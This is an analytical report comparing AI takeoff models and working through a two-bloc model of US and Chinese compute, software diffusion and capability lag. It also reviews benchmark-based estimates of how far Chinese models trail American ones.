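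In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden ask how fast AI would improve if it got better at improving itself while compute stayed fixed. According to the AI Futures Project, they rely mainly on how much less compute AI has needed over time to reach the same performance, and they convert every gain into an equivalent number of extra workers. Because compute is fixed in this kind of model, export controls could affect only its starting point.

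| Model | Compute variable | Largest developer's share | Countries or rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework | effective compute of the largest training run | no developers, only a largest run | none |
| GATE | the world's stock of compute | no developers, since one planner controls everything | none |
| AI Futures Project | the leading company's compute | all the compute in the model | none |
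| Davidson and Houlden | fixed | no share of a wider pool | none |

### The shared equations

All four models rest on the idea that better software is worth as much as more chips. Effective compute is

E = C × S

where C is the compute that goes into training and S is software efficiency. If S doubles, a developer can reach the same capability with half the chips. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 to 16 months, which means that S grew between 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year.

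Research raises S, but with diminishing returns. In its simplest form the relationship is

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−φ)

R is the amount of research. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and θ is a constant that makes the starting speed match the data.

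GATE measures R in dollars, starting from $5 billion a year, and uses 0.14 for λ and 0.32 for φ. With these values, doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by 10%, while each doubling of software efficiency S slows it by 20%. To keep progress at the same speed, the budget has to grow almost fivefold for every doubling of S.

The GATE paper gives two defaults for λ, 0.14 in the text and 0.0625 in a table. The table seems to have the default and the bottom of the range swapped, since only 0.14 reproduces the paper's starting growth rate of 70% a year. With 0.0625 and the other defaults unchanged, software would improve by about 12% a year.

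| GATE parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research spending (λ) | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
| How fast ideas get harder to find (φ) | 0.32 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Highest possible software efficiency, relative to 2025 | 10^4 | 50 to 10^8 |
| Effective compute needed to automate all tasks | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Part of the remaining distance over which automation happens | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
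| How steeply costs rise when chip supply grows fast (exponent) | 4 | 3 to 5 |

The ceiling on software efficiency slows growth gradually. Software improves at half the speed it otherwise would when it is halfway to the ceiling, counted in factors of ten. The fifth row covers the increase in effective compute from the first training run to full automation, about 11 factors of ten with the default values. AI takes over new tasks during the last 55% of that distance, which is almost a millionfold increase.

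### Where a chip shortage slows research

Whether a chip shortage slows software progress depends on what goes into R. Davidson's R combines labour, some of it automated, with compute for experiments. The AI Futures Project describes GATE as working the same way, but GATE's own paper uses total spending instead, to avoid tracking human and AI labour. GATE also divides compute only between training and inference, with none for experiments. In GATE, a company with plenty of money but too few chips would therefore improve its software as fast as before, so the model is poorly suited to studying export controls.

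The AI Futures Project's model can represent such a shortage. It calculates how many useful experiments a company completes, X, from two inputs:

X = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments raised to the power 0.65, so ten times as much compute raises K about 4.5-fold. L is coding labour, human and AI together, raised to the power 0.5, so four times as many coders double L. The weight a sets the relative importance of the two inputs. Because the exponent ρ is negative (about −0.16), neither input can fully replace the other, and a company with unlimited coders would still be limited by its compute.

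Nobody knows how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research. The AI Futures Project's 90% interval is 2 to 201 times. The effect of a chip shortage is easier to bound. A company with a tenth of the experiment compute would complete at most 4.5 times fewer experiments, and the reduction would be smaller if coding labour were also scarce.

The model then multiplies X by research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, to get R. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The taste of AI systems improves as effective compute grows, creating a feedback loop in which better systems choose better experiments and those experiments produce better systems.

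Developers use compute in this loop to train models, run experiments and run AI coders. A developer that loses half its chips can do less of each, so the effects compound.

The loop can also speed up without any new chips if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of research speed then takes less time than the one before, as happens in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations. If each doubling took 70% as long as the last, an endless series would take 3.3 times as long as the first doubling, although physical limits would stop it earlier. But in the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so five doublings take 7.4 times as long as the first.

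In the remaining 62% of simulations, progress depends on growth in compute and continued gains in coding. In some of them, progress stalls until the company gets more chips. A country's chip supply therefore matters most if software alone can't sustain the acceleration.

### What one pool gets wrong

GATE's planner can use a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia and a Google chip in Iowa for the same training run. Chinese developers used about 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so the planner has about 18% more compute than all non-Chinese developers combined.

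The leading company has far fewer than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the compute then in operation. The five developers with the most compute, all American, together probably used less than half of it. GATE reduces this problem by starting from the size of a real training run, but its planner can later use everyone else's chips.

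The division between the blocs will matter more as the leading companies take up more of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI illustrates the trend with two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would have about 80% after five years and all of it after 5.6 years. If 15% of the world's compute stayed with Chinese developers, the two companies would have all the rest after 5.0 years, and their compute could then grow only as fast as their own bloc's supply.

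A model that treats world compute as a single pool also gives it a single growth rate, even when the blocs' rates differ. In the low case for 2026, China's share of world compute falls from 15% to 8%. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold over the same period, the Chinese bloc's compute grows 1.3-fold and everyone else's 2.7-fold. GATE makes chips more expensive when supply expands quickly, but it applies one cost curve to the whole world, so it doesn't capture China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

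A single pool of compute also implies that every software discovery reaches everyone at once. In GATE, S multiplies the entire stock of compute, so a better training method found in San Francisco immediately makes every chip in China more productive. Some methods spread quickly. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But companies keep many of their methods secret, and code written for Nvidia's chips often runs worse on Huawei's.

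In the AI Futures Project's model, software improves only through the leading company's own research. The group sets the starting speed from the software progress it observed in 2024, so the model probably counts ideas from other companies and published papers as the leader's own. If export controls left Chinese researchers with less compute and they published fewer useful ideas, the leader's progress would slow in reality but not in the model.

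### The case for keeping one pool

Treating the world's AI compute as one pool is a reasonable approximation for predicting when AI will reach a milestone. The leading developers are American, and subtracting China's share reduces the total by only about two months of growth.

Other uncertainties are much larger. GATE's range for the effective compute needed to automate all tasks spans a factor of 100 million, which would take more than 11 years to cross if effective compute grew fivefold a year. The AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's forecast by about a year and a half within a few months. It also reports that Davidson's model, which originally gave 2040 for human-level AI, gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. Studying any of these inputs would improve the forecast dates more than counting Chinese chips would.

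In its documentation, Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. It recommends the model for general patterns because the specific numbers are much less reliable.

This defence doesn't work for the gap between the blocs. If automating all tasks takes 100 times more effective compute than expected, both blocs get there later. Much of the uncertainty about the requirement therefore cancels out when comparing the blocs, but errors in their shares of compute do not. A later date also leaves more time for unequal growth rates to change the gap. If one bloc's compute grows 2.7-fold a year and the other's grows 1.3-fold, the ratio between them roughly doubles every year. To estimate the capability gap, a model needs a separate stock of compute for each bloc and an assumption about how quickly software spreads between them.

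## A takeoff model with two blocs, worked through with numbers

Several published works treat China and the United States separately, but most of them estimate by judgement how quickly better software spreads between the two. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that speed.

### How published work separates China

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027. In it, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Beijing then starts to merge the country's AI companies into one project led by DeepCent. The project uses almost half of China's compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a site beside a nuclear power plant. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model.

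The compute forecast for AI 2027 quantifies this merger. China's share of the world's compute stays at about 13%, but the fraction of it used for frontier AI rises to 90%. Chinese frontier development therefore grows from 2 or 3% of world compute at the end of 2024 to 12% at the end of 2027, while the leading American company's share grows from 5% to 20%. The forecast has no equation for converting these shares into a lag in months.

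The AI Futures Project later explained why it expected China, with a fifth of America's compute, to trail by only three to six months through 2028. American compute is split among many companies, so a merged Chinese project could use 10% of the world's compute against 15 to 20% for the leading American one. Algorithmic secrets also leak, which the group thinks is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. It doubts that China could make up for its chips with more researchers, because they would have to wait for compute to run their experiments. It estimates that a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold.

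Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, is about economic output after AI can do both mental and physical work. Davidson assumes that output then feeds back into growth, so that bigger economies grow faster:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed of growth. If one economy starts 7.2 times as large as another, then by the time it has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown by only 14%, and the ratio between them is 63. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would still be 7.2.

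Davidson's strongest objection to his own argument is that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover. He concludes that a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls. His equation has no term for copying, so it can't show how much copying would keep the two economies from diverging.

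*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) also models two countries, China and the United States, but it simulates how AI affects their output, not how fast AI improves. It cites an estimate by a Chinese government-affiliated institute that China has 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States has 31%. Those shares would put China about three months ahead in compute, which is inconsistent with chip sales and customs records.

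The closest thing to a takeoff model with two countries comes from an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studied how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. Capability in his model runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader covers that distance in 18 months at full speed. The follower advances by

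follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

A bloc's own research rises with the square root of the compute that goes into it, and becomes ten times as productive between the two milestones. The last term is diffusion, or everything the follower learns from the leader's work, and δ is the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month.

Gan chose the numbers so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. This requires diffusion to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Both targets come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 81% therefore follows from the assumed catch-up time and does not measure how much China learns from American work.

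### The delay to the frontier

The calculations from here on are an original illustration, not a published forecast, and nobody has fitted them to data. They start with compute alone. If the world's compute grows g-fold a year and a bloc always has a share s of it, the bloc reaches any given amount later than the whole pool does, by

delay in years = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

The natural logarithm, ln, converts repeated multiplication into addition. The numerator is how much the bloc still has to grow to match the pool, and the denominator is how much it grows in a year.

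If the pool includes only the 72% of compute in the United States and grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay is 0.33 / 0.92 = 0.36 years, or 4.3 months. Removing only China's 10% from the pool gives a delay of 1.4 months, and removing the 15% that Chinese developers use, including rented chips, gives 2.1 months.

These delays don't accumulate. If the bloc's software depends only on its own compute, the bloc's whole history is the same as the pool's, 4.3 months later. If the bloc instead gets every software improvement as soon as the pool would have, the delay falls to 2.0 months. This second figure adds ln(3) to the denominator, because *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year.

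The division between companies matters far more. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and by the same formula it was 25 to 30 months behind an imaginary developer with every chip in the world. Merging two large American developers would bring the frontier forward by more than adding all of China's chips to the pool.

### The follower's lag

The same reasoning gives the time the Chinese bloc needs to reach the American bloc's present level. If R is the ratio of their compute and both grow g-fold a year,

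lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

With 72% against 10%, R is 7.2 and the lag is 1.97 / 0.92 = 2.15 years, or about 26 months. If both blocs also get the same software at the same time, and it improves h-fold a year, the lag becomes

lag in years = ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

This gives a lag of about 12 months if software improves threefold a year and 9 months if it improves sixfold. Faster software shortens the lag because it helps the follower match the leader's earlier capabilities with the chips it has. The compute ratio stays at 7.2, so the leader will have advanced further by then.

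*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes this pattern but gives no figures for individual countries. As efficiency improves, a developer with a moderate budget can reach a capability that the largest investor reached earlier, while the largest investor reaches a more advanced one.

| Compute ratio | Compute alone | Shared software, 3× a year | Shared software, 6× a year |
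|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 1 (compute owned) | 33 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 7.2 to 1 (compute by location) | 26 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 5.7 to 1 (compute used) | 23 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 2 to 1 (leading projects, 20% against 10%) | 9 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 to 1 (leading projects, 15% against 10%) | 5 months | 2 months | 2 months |

The last two rows use the shares that the AI Futures Project expected for the leading project in each country, and their results are close to its forecast of three to six months. That forecast depends on Chinese developers merging, but in 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others still divided China's compute. If both blocs divide their compute in similar proportions, the compute ratio between the leading developers is close to the ratio between the blocs, and the upper rows apply.

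The assumption of equally shared software is common. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses it to study developers with small budgets. The paper acknowledges that secret improvements could slow their catch-up substantially, but argues that these developers still catch up eventually if some progress reaches the whole field.

Two empirical papers suggest that software is shared less evenly than this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. In logarithms, shared software grew about a quarter as fast as compute. If that proportion held for the blocs, the lag would be about 21 months instead of 12. The same paper finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability.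 A difference that large between the blocs would outweigh the compute gap, whichever bloc it favored, but 61 is the extreme among individual developers, not a typical difference between countries.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help mainly at large scale. Developers at the compute frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller ones gained about as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. A Chinese developer that read about such a method on the day it was published would still benefit only once it had enough compute. If all improvements were like this, the lag would return to 26 months.

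### When each bloc does its own research

Software spreads neither instantly nor never, so the model needs a rule for the cases in between. Let the leader's software grow at a rate v, where threefold growth a year means v = ln(3) = 1.10. The follower does its own research with less compute and also copies:

follower's software growth = v × R^(−0.5) + d × G

G is the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs' software levels. The catch-up rate d is the annual rate at which copying closes that gap. At d = 1, a follower that did no research of its own would close 63% of the gap in a year if the leader stopped improving its software.

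The exponent of 0.5 means that research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also raises compute to a power in its equation for software progress. The leader has 7.2 times as much compute as the follower, so the follower's own research runs at 7.2^(−0.5) = 0.37 times the leader's speed.

The gap grows by 0.63 × v a year because the leader's research is faster, and shrinks by d × G because of copying. The two effects balance at

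G = 0.63 × v / d

The gap moves toward this size whether it starts smaller or larger. Since the leader's software grows at v, the follower is G / v behind, or 0.63 / d years. Gan's 10.6% a month corresponds to d = 1.28 a year, which gives a software lag of about six months.

The blocs also differ in compute, so the overall lag is longer than the software lag. The overall lag is an average of the 26-month compute lag and the software lag, weighted by how much each contributes to progress. When software improves threefold a year, compute gets 45% of the weight. At d = 1 the software lag is 7.5 months, so the overall lag is 0.45 × 26 + 0.55 × 7.5, or about 16 months.

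### What happens when the leader speeds up

Suppose AI begins to do much of the research and triples the rate v in both blocs, so that software improves 27-fold a year. The catch-up rate stays the same. The gap G triples, but the leader also covers a given gap three times as fast, so the software lag in months does not change.

| Catch-up rate d | Software lag | Software ratio at 3× a year | Overall lag at 3× a year | Software ratio at 27× a year | Overall lag at 27× a year |
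|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 months | 4.0 | 20 months | 62 | 17 months |
| 1 | 7.5 months | 2.0 | 16 months | 7.9 | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.4 | 14 months | 2.8 | 9 months |
| software shared at once | none | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 6 months |

At d = 1, the leader's software goes from twice as efficient as the follower's to eight times as efficient, though the software lag stays at 7.5 months. With chips included, the American bloc's effective compute goes from 14 times the Chinese bloc's to 57 times. The overall lag shrinks from 16 months to 12 because, when software improves faster, the gap in chips is equivalent to fewer months of progress. A follower could therefore trail by fewer months even as the gap in what its systems can do grows much larger.

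This result assumes that the follower's research speeds up as much as the leader's. If only the leader has AI good enough to triple its research speed, the software lag at d = 1 rises to 10.5 months and the software ratio to 18. The lag cannot exceed 1 / d years, here 12 months, however fast the leader becomes.

The gap also takes time to settle, moving halfway to its new size in ln(2) / d years, or about eight months at d = 1. A takeoff that lasted only a few months would end before copying had much effect.

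### If the leader stops

The catch-up time is how long the leader could halt while still staying ahead. Gan derives it for a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed a:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δ × gap / a

The ratio u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because there is less left to copy as the follower gets closer. In the two-bloc model u is 0.63 / 0.37 = 1.7, so the follower needs about 1.6 times its software lag to catch up. At d = 1, a lag of 7.5 months takes 12 months to close.

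Gan's follower is much weaker at research than the 7.2-fold compute gap between the blocs implies. At equal capability, it moves at 0.131 of the leader's speed, which under the square-root rule corresponds to a 58-fold gap. Gan also ran the model with stronger followers, keeping the six-month lag. A follower at 0.27 of the leader's speed caught up in 9.1 months, and one at 0.42 caught up in 7.6 months. The blocs' compute gives a speed of 0.37, at which the follower would catch up in about eight months instead of 12, so a pause by the United States alone would be riskier than in his main case.

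To keep its lead, a leader that slows down without stopping must do research at least as fast as the follower does on its own. The leader in Gan's model normally spends half its compute on capability research and could cut this to as little as 0.86%. With a compute gap of 7.2 to one, the minimum is about 7%, where both blocs put the same number of chips into research.

### Which assumptions matter most

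The delay to the frontier is the most robust result. It is one to four months for every combination of share and software speed tried above except one. When only China's 10% leaves the pool and software is unaffected, the delay is under three weeks.

The follower's lag changes more. Varying the exponent on compute from 0.25 to 1 moves the overall lag at d = 1 only from 14 to 17 months, while changing d from 2 to 0.5 moves it from 14 to 20. Gan's comparison of policies gives a similar result. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens his 12-month catch-up time by 2.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by 25%, which takes 44% less compute under the square-root rule, adds 1.5 months. He doesn't model the cost or effectiveness of either policy, and leaks may be harder to stop than shipments.

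Unequal growth can matter as much as d. If China's compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, as in the low case for 2026, the Chinese bloc would need 7.5 years to reach the present American level through chips alone. If shared software also improved threefold a year, it would need 17 months instead of 12. If American compute meanwhile grew 2.7-fold, the lag a year later would be 24 months. The formulas for a steady lag apply only while the ratio between the blocs stays constant.

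The software ratio is the most sensitive result because it depends exponentially on v / d. It ranges from 1.4 to 62 in the table, while the overall lag ranges only from 9 to 20 months for the same values. Forecasts of the gap in months are therefore more reliable than forecasts of how much more capable the leader's systems will be during a takeoff.

The model can also translate policy claims into values of d. Anthropic, an American developer that competes with Chinese ones, says the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's. At today's compute ratio, a 24-month lead requires d to fall to about 0.33, roughly a quarter of Gan's rate. If d stayed at Gan's rate and the compute ratio rose to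 20 to one, the lead would be about 22 months. A 24-month lead looks much more feasible with both a lower d and a higher compute ratio than with only one of them.

The lower end of that range shows a weakness of the model. Anthropic presents a 12-month American lead as an improvement, since it thinks Chinese developers now trail closely. But the model already gives 12 months when software is shared immediately, and about 15 at Gan's rate. Either the blocs' leading developers are closer in compute than the blocs are, or total compute predicts the lag poorly.

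### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that both blocs devote the same share of their compute to research. A bloc with many more paying customers would use more of its compute to serve them, so its research advantage would be smaller than its advantage in chips. The model also assumes that copying goes only one way, although the AI Futures Project thinks American companies take ideas from Chinese ones too. That would speed up the leader and so lengthen the lag.

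The takeoff model also leaves out theft of a finished AI model. If Chinese spies stole the leader's weights and methods, as they steal the weights in AI 2027, the software gap could drop to almost nothing overnight. The gap would then reopen as the leader kept making progress, and at d = 1 half of it would return after eight months.

In the model, software improvements also don't get harder to find as software gets better, so the model is unreliable when little software progress spreads between the blocs. With no copying, the software gap widens forever. In reality, the follower would make the leader's discoveries on its own when it reached the same level of compute, 26 months later. The lag formula gives more than 26 months when d is below about 0.29, so it should not be used there.

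The model also omits labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how easily cognitive labour can replace compute in research. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, the exponent is closer to 1, and a follower with plenty of AI researchers but few chips falls further behind than the square root implies.

The copying term is the most doubtful part. It assumes that a better leader helps the follower improve. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the skills where they lag. But once it accounts for how good a developer's previous model was, it finds no evidence that a stronger rival predicts a better next model. The catch-up in weak skills could come from diminishing returns, since early gains in any skill are easier than later ones, but the data can't identify the cause. If diminishing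 returns explain most of the catch-up, tighter secrecy in American laboratories would do less to lengthen China's lag than a low value of d suggests.

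## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and why the gap is smaller than the compute gap

On most measures, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to nine months. The two-bloc model gives a lag of 12 months at a compute gap of 7.2 to one, even if both blocs get each software improvement at the same time. Chinese developers therefore trail by less than the compute gap alone would imply, although the lag depends heavily on how evaluators measure it.

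### Turning test scores into months

Evaluators usually give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score, and find the first American model that scored at least as high as the best Chinese one. The lag is the time between the two models' releases.

Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese and American models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Between 2023 and December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Individual scores are uncertain by two or three points either way. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that uncertainty equals two or three months of progress.

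Because the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, the lag between open and closed models is a good proxy for China's lag behind America. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months since January, with a gap of 8 index points. But at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points equal seven months of progress. The two figures differ because the lag measures only how long ago an American model reached the Chinese score, and ignores how much American developers have improved their models since then.

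yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from another index, compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. In June GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), scored 51 and matched a GPT-5.4 model that was 3.4 months old. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties from the results of many models on many tasks, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

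CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag in July. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and matched a four-month-old model, Claude Opus 4.6, on cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber skills and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

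### Narrowing on some measures, widening on others

In an October report, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by a record low of 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

In late November, however, the Artificial Analysis index gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47. Ahmed (2026) reports these scores in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and says the lag may reach nine months.

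| Measure | Latest result | Earlier result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, CAISI | 6 months (July 2026) | 8 months (April 2026) | narrowing |
| Cyber tasks, UK AISI | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | 6 to 10 months (2025) | narrowing |
| LiveBench, The Business Times | 3% of the score (October 2026) | 9% (May 2026), 15% (earlier in 2026) | narrowing |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI | 4 months, 8 points (May 2026) | 3 months, 7 points | slightly wider |
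| Artificial Analysis index, Ahmed | 18 points (November 2026) | 9 points (June 2026) | widening |

Neither trend is reliable. Artificial Analysis changed its method between June and November, which is probably why the best Chinese score fell from 51 to 47 even though the newer model should be better. CAISI's two results also come from different tests. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included abstract reasoning puzzles, on which the model scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5, but its evaluation of GLM-5.2 did not.

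The gap on cyber tasks also narrowed before Chinese developers had to match the newest American models. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that GLM-5.2's results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. That is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, but the tests differ, so it is only weak evidence that the gap has widened again.

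### Why the measurements disagree

Benchmarks stop separating models when most models score close to the maximum. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems, where both scored above 95%. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. LiveBench has some of the same problem. Its 3% gap is between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, so the Chinese model lost about 14% more points than the American one.

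Developers can also choose which benchmarks they report. V4 Pro looked only two months behind on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public, so a developer could not have trained a model on those questions. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

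Inflated scores from developers probably don't bias the comparison much. SPAR (2026), a small research project, compared 194 scores published by companies with independent tests of the same models. The companies' own scores averaged five percentage points higher, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. But the measured gap between the countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

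The choice of test matters most for a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 beat the top American models at building web pages on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that such results make Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it is.

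A week later, British and American government testers published results that support this in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best American models did so on about 20.

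Other biases make Chinese models look worse than they are. Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. CAISI avoids this by running the models on its own servers. UK AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup for them.

Counting only publicly released American models makes the lag look shorter. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. A Chinese model that matched o3 in October 2025 would have been six months behind the release but ten behind the announcement. CAISI's April chart counts only publicly released models. Its July tests included Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on a test of writing working exploits, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Leaving out Mythos Preview would understate the American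 lead on that skill.

This evidence best fits a lag of six to eight months in general capability, since the shortest estimates come from public benchmarks and from models released just before a jump in American capability. The lag is probably longer for some advanced cyber skills.

### Old capabilities get cheaper

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, which helps both blocs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the access effect, which lets the follower reach the leader's earlier capabilities with less compute, from the performance effect, which lets the leader use the same savings to build a more capable model.

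Training figures from Epoch AI show both effects:

| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

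Two years after GPT-4, DeepSeek beat it by almost 11 points with a sixth of the compute. OpenAI used about three times GPT-4's compute to train GPT-5, which scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. Moonshot then came within 5 points of GPT-5, or about four months of progress at the usual rate, with a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute. The compute figures cover only the training runs, not the experiments that came before them.

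If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it takes 22 months to fall 7.2-fold. Growth in the follower's own stock of chips shortens the wait to 12 months. Other causes have to explain the remaining difference between 12 months and the measured lag. They would need to have the same effect as 2.2 times as many chips to shorten the wait to seven months, and 3.7 times as many to shorten it to four.

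### Most American compute doesn't belong to the leading developers

Chinese developers compete with individual American companies, each of which uses only part of the American bloc's compute. In December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 620,000, according to median estimates by Epoch AI. Their combined 6.1 million was 31% of the 20 million H100e sold by then and 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, served cloud customers or belonged to smaller AI companies.

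A Chinese company that used 540,000 H100e would have trailed OpenAI by about seven months, if both companies had the same software and their compute grew 2.5-fold a year. That is about a sixth of the 3.1 million H100e available to Chinese developers at home and abroad, or a quarter of the 2.1 million inside China. One or two of the largest companies may have had that much. But the best Chinese models in the tests above came mostly from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which are much smaller than ByteDance or Alibaba. A start-up with 100,000 H100e would have trailed by 17 months on the same assumptions. The division of American compute among many companies therefore explains much of China's position only if Chinese compute is less divided, and there are no comparable public estimates for individual Chinese developers.

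American developers also have more customers to serve. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, which left the equivalent of roughly 870,000 H100 chips for research and training. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Having fewer paying customers leaves a company more of its chips for research but less money to buy new ones.

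### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, records its answers and sometimes its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This is much cheaper than finding out by experiment what a good answer looks like. Anthropic says its Chinese competitor Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. The count doesn't show how many of the answers Alibaba used for training, or how much they helped.

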